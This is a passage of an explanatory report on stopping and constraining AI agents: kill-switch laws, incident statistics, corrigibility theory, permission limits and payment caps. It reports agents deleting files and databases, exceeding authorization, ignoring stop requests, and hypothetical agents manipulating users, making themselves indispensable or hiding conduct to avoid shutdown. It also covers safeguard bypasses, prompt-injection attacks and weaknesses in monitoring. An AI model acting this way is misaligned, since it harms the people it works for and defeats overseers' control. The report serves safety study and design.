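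Shutting down more systems does not always stop an agent more completely. Cutting the power to a data centre does not recall messages or payments that an agent has already sent, and Perez warns that it may destroy the logs investigators need to find out what happened. For the finance manager, cancelling one bank login would stop the payments, keep the records and leave everyone else's software running. The software company Salesforce sells a product that takes this approach. According to Scribner, an operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company's account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. This can work only with services that check those credentials.

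Some proposals would put the off switch in the chips. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a valid operating licence. Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley described a similar idea to Hall, in which each chip in a data centre would stop unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. Nobody would have to find a runaway system to stop it, because its chips would stop by default. Scribner reports that versions of the technology exist, but that engineers would need to harden them against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

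Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and legally cut off an AI system's electricity. They think a power cut would be most wanted against a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable hardware. If the companies involved refused to act, the government would realistically have to go to court. Even then, officials might not know where the system was, and cutting the grid connection might not be enough. In two recent events, backup generators and other on-site power kept data centres running after they had lost grid power.

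### Half an hour to decide

An off switch within easy reach can still be too slow. If an agent does harm at a steady rate, the total harm before it stops is

$$\text{harm} = \text{rate} \times (\text{time to notice} + \text{time to decide} + \text{time to halt})$$

The emergency procedure OpenAI adopted after the Hugging Face break-in shortens the first two of these times, because a monitor raises the alarm and staff must pause the activity unless they show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

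The most important part of OpenAI's 30-minute rule is that it leads to a pause when staff cannot tell whether an alarm is real. Under an ordinary procedure, they may let the system run while they investigate. Eran Kahana of Stanford told Hall that off switches depend on companies deciding in advance how they will respond. The rule is such a decision, and it spares an employee from having to justify an expensive interruption in the middle of the night.

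Half an hour is short compared with the days that the Hugging Face break-in lasted, but a payments agent that makes 4,000 payments an hour could send 2,000 before anyone had to act. OpenAI eventually aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Scribner. These would cut decision time almost to zero, but a false alarm would then interrupt the work before anyone had looked at the alarm.

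The rule also cannot help if monitoring fails to raise an alarm. Researchers from METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. Anthropic has since patched some of them.

### When stopping does harm

Someone deciding whether to use an off switch has to compare the damage from stopping with the damage it might prevent. If there is a probability $q$ that an alarm is real, and a stop would prevent harm $H$ at a cost $C$, then stopping is worthwhile when

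$$qH > C, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{C}{H}$$

Suppose a fraud would cost the furniture maker $40,000. While the company still employs two clerks who used to pay the bills, switching the agent off for a few days costs $2,000, so the finance manager should do it if she thinks the chance of fraud is above 5 per cent. A year later the clerks have left and nobody remembers how to pay a supplier by hand. The same stop now costs $20,000 in late fees and delayed timber, so she needs to be more than 50 per cent sure. An alarm with a 20 per cent chance of being real would have justified a stop in the first year but not in the second, even though the agent is no safer and the button still works.

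In some settings, an abrupt stop can cause an accident. Perez describes how chemical plants need trained operators to shut equipment down in a particular order, because stopping everything at once can release the substances the stop was meant to contain. Stopping one train on a railway affects the trains behind it. An AI system that controls physical equipment, or that many other systems rely on, may need a planned shutdown for the same reason. S.B. 1047 included a requirement that developers consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

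Companies can limit the disruption that stopping an AI system causes. The furniture maker could retain one clerk who knows how to pay urgent bills, and switch the agent off for a day every few months to check that the clerk can cope. Perez argues more generally for fallbacks that do not depend on AI. Companies can also stop only some of a system's activities. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached a critical level of ability in cyberattacks. It paused only the internal activities that did not meet its strengthened security controls, and continued developing the model in isolated environments.

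### A stop broader than its order

A developer may be unable to stop a system as narrowly as an order requires. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. According to Perez, it was the same model as Claude Mythos 5 but had classifiers that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 lacked some of these safeguards and went only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers.

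On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The government pointed to a demonstrated way of bypassing the safeguards. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality. Their locations would not have been enough, since people may live outside their country of citizenship. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down, according to an Axios story that Perez cites.

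This showed that a developer can withdraw a model from its own servers. It also showed that people can still dispute the reasons for stopping a system even when stopping it is technically possible. The government published no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

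Anthropic then trained a classifier to block the bypass and restored access in stages. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Perez notes that existing rules for stopping AI systems include almost nothing on how to decide what evidence would justify switching a system back on.

A better-prepared developer might have been able to exclude only the users named in the order, but it would have had to collect proof of nationality from its customers in advance, which intrudes on their privacy. A developer that wants to be able to cut off only some users has to decide before any emergency which differences between users are worth recording.

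### What happened in 1,213 incidents

Perez had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Perez excluded 187 of the 1,400 incidents because AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

In 972 of these incidents, or about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm. Perez does not count withdrawing a system afterwards as stopping it. The 972 therefore include a 2016 incident in which a security robot at a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol, although the mall took its robots out of service within days.

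Where a stop did occur, an institution was usually responsible:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| An automatic technical cutoff | 32 |

The automatic cutoff is closest to what most people imagine an off switch to be, but it operated in fewer than 3 per cent of all the incidents. Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay in 2016, within a day of launch, is a more typical stop.

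Perez also asked whether a stop would have been possible in the 972 incidents without one. He found none in which it was impossible even in principle. In 340, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, either no one had the legal authority to use an existing means of stopping it, or the technical means did not exist. Which of these was missing depended heavily on the kind of harm:

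| Kind of harm | Legal authority missing | Technical means missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |

The missing element also depended on how independently the system acted. It was legal in 87 per cent of cases where the system only returned an output for people to use, and technical in 30 of the 35 cases involving agentic systems. But 23 of those 30 involved vehicles or robots and 6 involved software agents, so this is limited evidence about systems like the payments agent.

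Going by the totals, lawmakers could do more good by giving somebody the authority to stop harmful systems than by demanding better shutdown buttons. But 506 of the 632 cases are in the legal column partly because Perez counted deepfakes and other harmful content spread through platforms as legal gaps, although reliably screening such content isn't technically feasible either. Moving 190 cases from the legal to the technical column would make the two equal, and the informational category alone has 236 cases in the legal column, so a reader who disagrees with this classification could plausibly reach a different conclusion.

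The classification by language models adds more uncertainty. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80 per cent of incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only 60 per cent. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For feasibility it was 0.32, which implies that the models would have agreed about 41 per cent of the time by chance. Kappa can understate agreement when most cases belong to one category, as they do here, but 0.32 is still low for a judgment so important to the argument. There is no kappa for the choice between a legal and a technical gap.

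Perez settled the models' disagreements with rules he had fixed in advance, and decided the cases involving agents or physical harm himself. He also re-examined 24 difficult incidents on which both models had agreed, and changed the classification of 5.

The database also over-represents failures. If an engineer notices a problem and switches a system off before it hurts anyone, the incident is unlikely to be reported. The true share of dangerous situations in which people stop the system in time is therefore probably higher than 20 per cent, though nobody knows by how much. Unreported successes would not change the finding that 340 incidents continued even though somebody could have stopped them.

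### Who may order a stop

Legislators have started to address who should have the authority to shut down AI systems, but few of their measures are in force. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that it is still unclear who would use this power, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

The European Union has gone furthest in writing an off switch into law. Article 14 of its AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system, such as one used to screen job applicants, be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The developer must build this in, and the organisation using the system appoints the people who can use it. Perez points out that the Act does not define a safe state and gives no public authority the power to use the button. These duties do not apply yet. The National Law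 Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow down or shut down a system after certain serious incidents. The bill was still in committee at the end of November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Ted Lieu, its sponsor, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January. If Congress doesn't, he will have to introduce it again.

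The bill covers only systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Developers would have to report incidents within 15 days and could face penalties of $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The revenue test could exclude an open-weight model that its developer gives away. Read literally, the test could also exclude a new model such as Fable 5, which had earned nothing the year before its release. The bill also leaves out incidents during structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others. The Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu introduced the bill, began in an internal test of an unreleased model.

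Perez credits the bill with including several ways to stop a system: stopping the model from producing output, ending access to it, suspending a particular pattern of use and shutting the system down. The bill would also preserve the model and its records. It does not say in what order to take these measures, and it does not cover the chips or the power supply.

On 18 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order that asked experts to consider an emergency shutoff but did not require one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). The experts' recommendations, which the state published two months later, would require companies to develop verified plans for shutting down their models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI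 safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the state would use this power when companies refused to act themselves. Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they could shut those systems down, which would reveal if an update had disconnected the shutdown button. They would also have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. None of this is law yet, but legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to move quickly.

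Hale (2026) reported on 14 September that the UK government had rejected calls for an AI off switch. The title, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, quotes the objection that if Britain acted alone, superintelligent systems built in the United States would overwhelm it anyway. Perez lists the UK among countries with no binding AI statute in July 2026.

### An international off switch

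If one country's off switch leaves other countries' systems running, countries could build one together. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue for this in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). Their off switch would be the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure needed to restrict dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide, not just a way to halt one running system. Countries would build it first and could later use it for a coordinated halt.

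Governments can agree to build the machinery for a halt in advance without agreeing that AI is already too dangerous. They only have to agree that they might one day want to stop, and that they could not then build the machinery in a week. Inspectors would need to know where the most powerful chips are, and governments would need ways to check that others had stopped. Without such checks, a country that halted its own developers could fall behind a rival that cheated.

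In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for a related capability, an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Perez observes that controlling the pace of development does not settle how to stop a system already operating. Barnett and Scher's proposal is broader because it also covers deployment.

Somebody could misuse an off switch this powerful. If chips needed a signal every minute to keep running, a government that controlled the signal could threaten to shut down another country's hospitals and banks, and a hacker could shut them down by blocking it. Countries could reduce this danger by dividing control. Suppose five countries hold keys and any three can order a halt. If each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly wanting a halt, and they decide independently, the chance that at least three do is about 0.1 per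 cent. If each has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing to a halt in a real emergency, the chance that at least three agree is about 99 per cent. Both figures would be much worse if three of the countries were close allies that always voted together, or if all five relied on the same mistaken intelligence.

False alarms would be a problem even with honest governments. If a warning system had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm each day, and a real emergency occurred once every ten years, there would be about 3.65 false alarms for each real one. Only about 22 per cent of alarms would be genuine. Halting the world's AI systems after every alarm would be very expensive, and after two or three mistakes governments might ignore the next one. They could start with a narrower measure, such as pausing the largest training runs, while they checked whether the alarm was real. This would work only if the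 danger grew slowly enough to allow the check.

The hardest objection to answer is that AI spreads. An international agreement cannot recall open-weight models from private computers, and chips already in use may lack remote controls. A country that refused to join could host developers from all the others. Barnett and Scher's case is strongest if the most dangerous systems need large numbers of specialised chips, because governments can find big data centres more easily than laptops. As developers learn to do more with less computing power, the off switch would have to cover more and smaller machines, so it would need to be more intrusive the longer countries wait to build it.

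## What a perfectly reliable switch leaves undecided

Suppose engineers have solved every technical problem with the furniture maker's off switch. The payments agent always obeys a request to stop, the stop reaches every sub-agent and scheduled payment, and the finance manager always has the switch within reach. She no longer has to worry about interference or about parts of the system that keep running, but three of the five premises behind the case for an off switch still have to hold. She must notice trouble in time, be willing to act, and be able to cope with the consequences of a stop.

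### A request between two decisions

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, worked out what people can count on from a system that shuts down when asked, and what else they need. They describe a shutdown problem as a sequence, which looks like this for the payments agent:

1. The agent makes its first decision, $D_1$. This covers everything it has done so far, including writing the report that the finance manager reads.
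2. The finance manager decides whether to request a shutdown. If she does, $H = 0$.
3. The agent decides how to respond, $D_2$.
4. The agent and its sub-agents either shut down, in which case $S = 0$, or keep running.
5. The outcome has some value to her, $U$, where zero is neutral.

Carey and Everitt separate the agent's response from the shutdown itself because an agent may agree to stop after starting a sub-agent that doesn't stop. Pulling the plug can also shut down an agent regardless of what it decides.

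They call an agent obedient if a request to shut down always leads to a shutdown:

$$P(S = 0 \mid \text{do}(H = 0)) = 1$$

The "do" means that somebody makes the request regardless of the circumstances, so the agent must obey even a request that the finance manager would never normally make. A perfectly reliable switch guarantees obedience. Shutdown instructability, their version of corrigibility, has two further conditions:

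- **Vigilance.** The finance manager requests a shutdown whenever, given what she can see, stopping has a higher expected value for her than continuing. The agent must act in ways that ensure this, so it can't mislead her into leaving it on. She may also request shutdowns that turn out to be unnecessary.
- **Caution.** If the agent shuts down, the expected value to her is at least zero.

### When people end up no worse off

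If an agent is shutdown instructable, the finance manager can expect to do at least as well as if it had shut down:

$$\mathbb{E}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}[U_{\text{off}}] \ge 0$$

The first inequality follows from sorting the situations she might face into two groups, according to what she can see. In one group, stopping is better than continuing. Because she is vigilant, she asks for a shutdown, the agent obeys, and she gets exactly the value of stopping. In the other group, continuing is at least as good as stopping. Her average over both groups therefore can't be lower than the value of stopping every time. The second inequality is the caution condition.

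Without caution, an agent could stay on by making itself indispensable. If it kept the suppliers' records in a form nobody else could read, stopping it might cost the company $500,000 and leaving it on $400,000. A vigilant manager would then leave it on. Caution also matters because the first inequality compares continuing with stopping only from the time of the request. If the agent has already sent $300,000 to the wrong accounts, the company has lost that money even if the agent now stops.

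The guarantee depends heavily on the finance manager being vigilant. This is harder than it sounds, because vigilance is judged by how the agent really behaves, which she may not know. Suppose the ledger looks normal on 100 days. On 99 of them the agent saves the company $1,000 a day, and on the other it loses $150,000 that the ledger doesn't show. The company loses an average of $510 a day, so a vigilant manager would have to switch the agent off even though the ledger looks normal. If the hidden loss were only $50,000, the company would gain an average of $490 a day, and she could leave the agent running and still count as vigilant, even on the day of the loss.

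*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that a system can be corrigible and still do people more harm than good on average. Its own design benefits people only on the assumption that the overseer is vigilant and that shutting down does no harm. Conitzer notes that letting people shut an AI system down works well only if they can judge when to do so and act on that judgment. He thinks "neither is a given", since people may struggle to assess the system or be tempted to keep enjoying its benefits.

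Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that would pursue any objective within the limits set by obedience, vigilance and caution. To apply it directly, designers would need to know what the human really values. If they knew that, they could build an agent that maximised those values, and the human would have much less need to give instructions. Carey and Everitt therefore suggest approximations, such as AI advisers that debate a plan's merits in front of the human.

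### Shutting down without being asked

An agent could also protect people who are not watching it. Carey and Everitt call an agent "shutdown aligned" if it shuts down whenever stopping would be better given what the human can see, even if she doesn't ask it to. If the agent is also cautious, people do not lose on average.

A shutdown-aligned agent can still deny people control. Carey and Everitt imagine a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what he asks. If it has worked out what he values, it may still end the conversation whenever that would leave him better off. But if he came to care mainly about being obeyed, he would be worse off with this chatbot than if it had shut down.

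Non-obstruction requires that people do at least as well with the system on as they would with it off, even if their values change and their requests change to match. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent meets this requirement exactly when it is obedient and ensures vigilance, as long as the change in values doesn't itself make people less vigilant.

### Better off, but outside the role

Even an agent that meets all these conditions may act outside its assigned role. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person might let it continue because the benefit of the cure outweighs the harm of the manipulation.

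The payments agent could do something similar on a smaller scale by moving the company's spare cash to an account that pays more interest, earning an extra $5,000 a month. The finance manager never authorized it to make that decision, but when she finds out, she would rather keep the extra interest than switch the agent off. The guarantee holds because she is better off than she would be with the agent shut down. The agent has still made an investment decision for the company, and next time it may choose a worse account.

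*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), which collects 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions, argues that acting outside the assigned scope harms the delegation itself even when it causes no other damage. This seems right, because a company divides up decisions partly to know who is responsible for each one, and even a profitable decision by the wrong party undermines that.

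### A veto on continuing

An off switch gives the finance manager a veto over whether the agent continues. Her agent can pay invoices, approve them, add suppliers and change bank details, but its role is only to pay invoices. The switch turns all four abilities on or off together, so she cannot use it to leave the agent able to pay invoices but unable to do the rest. While the agent is on, it decides how to use these abilities, and whether it stays within its role depends on its training, its instructions and its access.

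*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on harmless jobs such as tidying a folder. When the instructions didn't specify the limits of its authority, Claude Code exceeded them in 17.1 per cent of runs. In one run it deleted every file in the folder, including the only copy of some passwords. When the instructions did specify the limits, it always stayed within them in the matching scenarios, and a better off switch would not have changed either result.

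The finance manager could try to keep the agent in its role by pressing the switch whenever it was about to leave it. She would have to see each decision before it took effect and recognise that it was outside the role. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people under conditions that made this much easier. Participants without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action, and they approved 40 per cent of those that went beyond the task (96 of 238).

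Thirty of those approvals were for a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. Excluding the call, the share is still 32 per cent, and 12 of the 34 people let the assistant read private messages. The participants had nothing of their own at stake, so a finance manager might be more careful. But she would also have far more than 18 actions to check, and an off switch does not pause the agent to ask her about each one.

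### What the agent does before the stop

Suppose the payments agent starts making 30 wrong payments an hour, each of $2,000. The finance manager notices after five hours, and the agent stops half an hour later. By then it has made

$$30 \times (5 + 0.5) = 165 \text{ wrong payments}$$

and the company has paid out $330,000. The switch worked perfectly. The table shows how much the company would lose if she noticed or stopped the problem sooner:

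| Time until she notices | Time from noticing to stopping | Wrong payments | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 30 minutes | 165 | $330,000 |
| 5 hours | None | 150 | $300,000 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 45 | $90,000 |
| 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 | $40,000 |

An instant stop would save only $30,000, because the agent had done most of the damage before anyone noticed. Any dispute over who may order the stop would cost another $1,000 a minute. Noticing after one hour instead of five would save $240,000.

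A thief will not return the money, but a genuine supplier that was paid twice may return the extra payment or deduct it from the next bill.

Irreversible actions can also happen faster than anyone could react. Mallett's *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (2026) reports that an agent in the code editor Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* describes a developer's allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. At a steady rate, someone who stopped it after 30 seconds would still have lost about 14,000 files. The lost work can also be substantial. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes how an agent with access to a production server reportedly erased months of editing.

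Carey and Everitt suggest training methods that favour actions with small or reversible effects. Designers can use these methods without knowing exactly what people value. The methods also take effect before any damage is done, whereas an off switch can do so only if somebody sees the damage coming.

### A role that grows by small steps

An agent may also leave its role so gradually that no single step seems worth a shutdown. The payments agent might first correct a supplier's phone number, then update an address, and a few months later change a bank account. Each time, the finance manager must either tolerate a small overstep or stop all payments.

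Suppose stopping the agent costs $2,000 at first. Each task it takes over adds $500 to the harm that a stop would prevent, but adds $600 to the cost of stopping, because another employee forgets how to do the work. After 20 such tasks, a stop would prevent $10,000 of harm and cost $14,000. Pressing the button was never worth the cost, even if nobody at the company wanted the agent to have any of those tasks. Sienicki and Sienicki argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) that people's practical ability to reverse a delegation matters, not just their nominal right to do so.

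Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, found complaints of this sort among Reddit users. Of 6,623 descriptions of agents failing their users, 498 concerned work outside the task. Another 52 concerned an agent leaving its role, for example by rewriting a document it was supposed to give advice on. These figures don't measure how often agents overstep, because people post only about what they notice, and mostly about what annoys them.

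### Errors that nobody recognises

Mittal and colleagues also asked 73 experienced users to rate different kinds of failure. The kinds they rated most serious tended to be those they thought hardest to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61. Getting around a security control was one example. The researchers did not measure how often users actually missed each kind of failure. Users who had experienced a failure rated it as milder and easier to notice, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the pattern. Even so, the pattern is a bad sign for a safeguard that people use only after they notice something wrong.

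Some errors are hard to notice. Suppose the payments agent misreads suppliers' terms and misses discounts worth $10,000 a month. Every payment goes to the right supplier for an approved invoice, and nobody complains. After 33 months the company has lost $330,000, as much as it lost in five and a half hours of wrong payments. The finance manager could have stopped the agent at any time, but she saw no reason to.

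### What a stop can teach

A defender of the off switch can reply that it is also useful before and after someone presses it. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* argues that an agent that seeks power but does not resist shutdown would probably do limited damage, because people would shut it down as soon as they noticed. It also wouldn't plan to avoid shutdown by hiding its intentions. After each stop, people can find out what went wrong and change the agent before restarting it. The agent may also behave better if it expects to be switched off for misconduct.

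The threat of shutdown can influence only an agent that would rather stay on. If the agent values leaving its role at 5 and avoiding shutdown at 50, the threat deters it only when the chance of getting caught is above 10 per cent. The proposals that make agents indifferent to shutdown therefore also remove this deterrent. An agent that wants to stay on might respond to the threat by hiding its behaviour instead of improving it, so deterrence works best when people can check what the agent did without relying on its account.

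Review after a stop is more promising, because it can help whatever the agent's motives. One participant in the study by Mittal and colleagues threw away an agent's unrequested changes, redid the work, and from then on stated the limits of each task and checked every change. Qu and colleagues' results suggest that stating the limits can make a large difference. Developers may be learning too. Complaints about agents departing from instructions and plans fell from 31 to 21 per cent of the failures that Mittal and colleagues found on Reddit between January 2025 and June 2026. This is a share rather than a count, though, and complaints about agents wasting time and resources rose over the same period.

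Training could also reinforce good behaviour. *The Veto Variable* discusses a mechanism from the researcher Paul Christiano, in which rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown might make corrigibility stable. But this would teach the payments agent to stop when told, not to leave suppliers' bank details alone.

Review works when the errors are noticeable, the first one is affordable, and people fix the cause before restarting. A company with two hundred unpaid suppliers would be tempted to restart the agent before fixing the cause. Even a perfect review only prevents the same error from happening again. If the agent has ten different faults and each costs $500 before somebody stops it, the company can find them all for $5,000. At $330,000 each, it will lose $3.3 million, unless the first review also leads it to cap the agent's hourly spending.

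## Permissions that restrict what the system may decide

The furniture maker can let its agent pay invoices without letting it change suppliers' bank details by setting up the accounting software to accept the first command from the agent and reject the second. This is a permission limit, a restriction that something outside the model enforces on a system's actions or decisions. A forged email may still convince the agent that the timber supplier has a new account, but if the agent sends the command to update the record, the software will reject it and leave the record unchanged.

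Telling an agent to stay in its role does not limit its permissions. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages from her real inbox and ignored her when she told it to stop. The agent could delete email, and nothing outside the model required her confirmation first. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) consider natural language too imprecise to enforce permissions by itself, because a phrase such as "sensitive data" can mean different things in different contexts.

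### Permissions scoped to a task

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built a program that sits between an agent and its tools, the commands through which it affects anything outside itself. The program holds a list of rules, each of which names a tool and sets conditions on how the agent may use it. For the payments agent, the list might look like this:

| Command | Condition |
|---|---|
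| Read an invoice | None |
| Pay an invoice | A manager has approved it, and the amount and account match the company's records |
| Email a supplier | The address is on the supplier list |
| Change bank details | No rule, so the program always blocks it |

Ordinary software checks each command against the rules, without using an AI model, and blocks any command that no rule allows. It can then end the run, ask the user what to do, or send the agent an error message so the agent can continue with the rest of its task.

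Few people would write such a list for every task, so Progent has a language model draft one from the user's request and revise it as the agent learns more. This creates an opening for an attacker, who could plant text that persuades the model to add a dangerous permission. Progent therefore compares the old policy $P$ with the proposed policy $P'$. If $A(P)$ is the set of commands that $P$ allows, the new policy takes effect automatically only when

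$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

which means that it allows nothing the old one blocked. Any other change needs approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel and office tasks while attackers hide instructions in the material the agents read. Attacks on an agent running GPT-4o succeeded 39.9 per cent of the time without Progent and 1.0 per cent with it, and the agent did its ordinary tasks about as well. In this test, the software approved every request to widen the permissions, as a careless user might. When a person reviewed the first policy and each request to widen it, no attacks succeeded. Only 6 per cent of policy updates were requests to widen permissions.

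Much simpler lists also help. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reanalyses AgentDojo's results for a filter that has a language model choose the relevant tools before the agent starts, and removes the others. The filter cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 45.7 to 6.5 per cent without lowering performance on ordinary tasks. But it can only allow or remove whole tools, so it would leave the payments agent able to pay anyone or unable to pay at all.

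These permissions fail when they are too broad. If the finance manager lets the agent pay "any supplier" when she means "any approved invoice", the software will enforce the wrong rule. South and colleagues recommend basing permissions mainly on resources, such as files and accounts, because people can list these more easily than they can describe every acceptable task. A language model can turn the user's wishes into formal rules, which the user then checks.

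### A daily cap on payments

An agent can also do harm by using a permitted command too often. The faulty agent made 30 wrong payments an hour, each for $2,000, and cost the company $330,000 before it stopped. It made them with a command it needed for its job.

Suppose the bank lets the agent pay out no more than $10,000 a day without the finance manager's approval. Before each payment, the bank's software adds the amount to the day's total. If the new total would exceed $10,000, it holds the payment until she approves or rejects it. The faulty agent then reaches the cap after

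$$\frac{\$10{,}000}{\$2{,}000} = 5 \text{ wrong payments}$$

which takes it ten minutes. The other 160 wrong payments wait in a queue. If the finance manager rejects them all, the company loses $10,000, about 97 per cent less than before. She may also notice the fault sooner, since the queue starts growing after ten minutes.

The cap delays genuine payments too. Suppose the agent normally pays 20 genuine invoices a day, also of $2,000 each. Five go out at once and 15 wait for the finance manager. If she spends three minutes on each, that is 45 minutes of work every day, and suppliers may wait until she is free. On the day of the fault, all 20 genuine payments could end up in the queue among the 160 wrong ones. Other caps would have different effects:

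| Daily cap | Loss from the fault if she rejects every wrong payment | Genuine payments that wait on a normal day | Her time on a normal day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $330,000 | 0 | 0 |
| $40,000 | $40,000 | 0 | 0 |
| $10,000 | $10,000 | 15 | 45 minutes |
| $0 | $0 | 20 | 60 minutes |

A cap of $40,000 prevents most of the loss without delaying anything on a normal day. Lowering it to $10,000 saves another $30,000 whenever such a fault occurs, but takes about 188 hours of her time over 250 working days. At $60 an hour, that costs $11,250 a year. The lower cap is worth having only if the company expects such a fault more often than about once every 32 months, or more often still if late payments annoy suppliers.

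The company could also limit the rate of payments. With a limit of four an hour, the faulty agent would have made 22 wrong payments in five and a half hours and lost $44,000, while the 20 genuine payments would still fit into a working day. For actions that nobody can undo, the company could cap the number allowed or require a waiting period, such as a day's delay before the first payment to any new account.

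A cap also has to work when several commands arrive at once. If $2,000 of the allowance remains and two sub-agents check it at the same moment, both may find enough money and pay, together exceeding the cap. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that prevents this by reserving the amount before it issues the agent a credential for a single payment.

Because the allowance renews every morning, an unnoticed fault can still cost the company $10,000 a day, which would add up to the same $330,000 after 33 days.

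### Asking a person first

Some decisions are too important to leave to the agent but come up too often to forbid. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes software that blocks actions on a forbidden list, allows those on a low-risk list, and refers the rest to a person. The lists depend on how much damage an action could do and whether anyone could reverse it. The furniture maker might forbid changes to the approval records, allow small payments to known accounts, and require approval to add a supplier.

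Each approval should cover one exact action. Otherwise, an agent with permission to pay $200 could use it to pay $20,000. If a person refuses a request, the command does not run, but the agent may look for another way to do the same thing. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, saw the agent try another approach, and could not tell whether it was still within the intended boundary. A refusal therefore needs to block the result, such as money reaching a certain account, and not just one command that would produce it.

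People also get used to approving requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the figure does not show how many dangerous ones people miss. The blog Hyrax describes a more direct test by Anthropic, in which people caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. The rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An AI classifier caught 89 per cent of the same commands, but it still missed 116, and relying on it makes enforcement depend on a model's judgment again.

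Permission requests can be hard to judge even when the user is paying attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

Yan found that more actions beyond an agent's task went ahead when people set permission rules in advance (60 per cent) than when they had to decide on every action (40 per cent). Yan recruited some of the people who set rules later than the others, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The 35 people who set rules chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and when the software then asked them about actions beyond the task, they approved 133 out of 199. The "never"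 rules blocked all 31 of these actions that they covered.

If the finance manager approved 40 per cent of the 160 wrong payments in her queue, another 64 would go out and the loss would rise from $10,000 to $138,000. She would do better to set a higher cap and examine a few payments carefully than to set a low cap and approve a long queue out of habit.

### Planning without reading untrusted text

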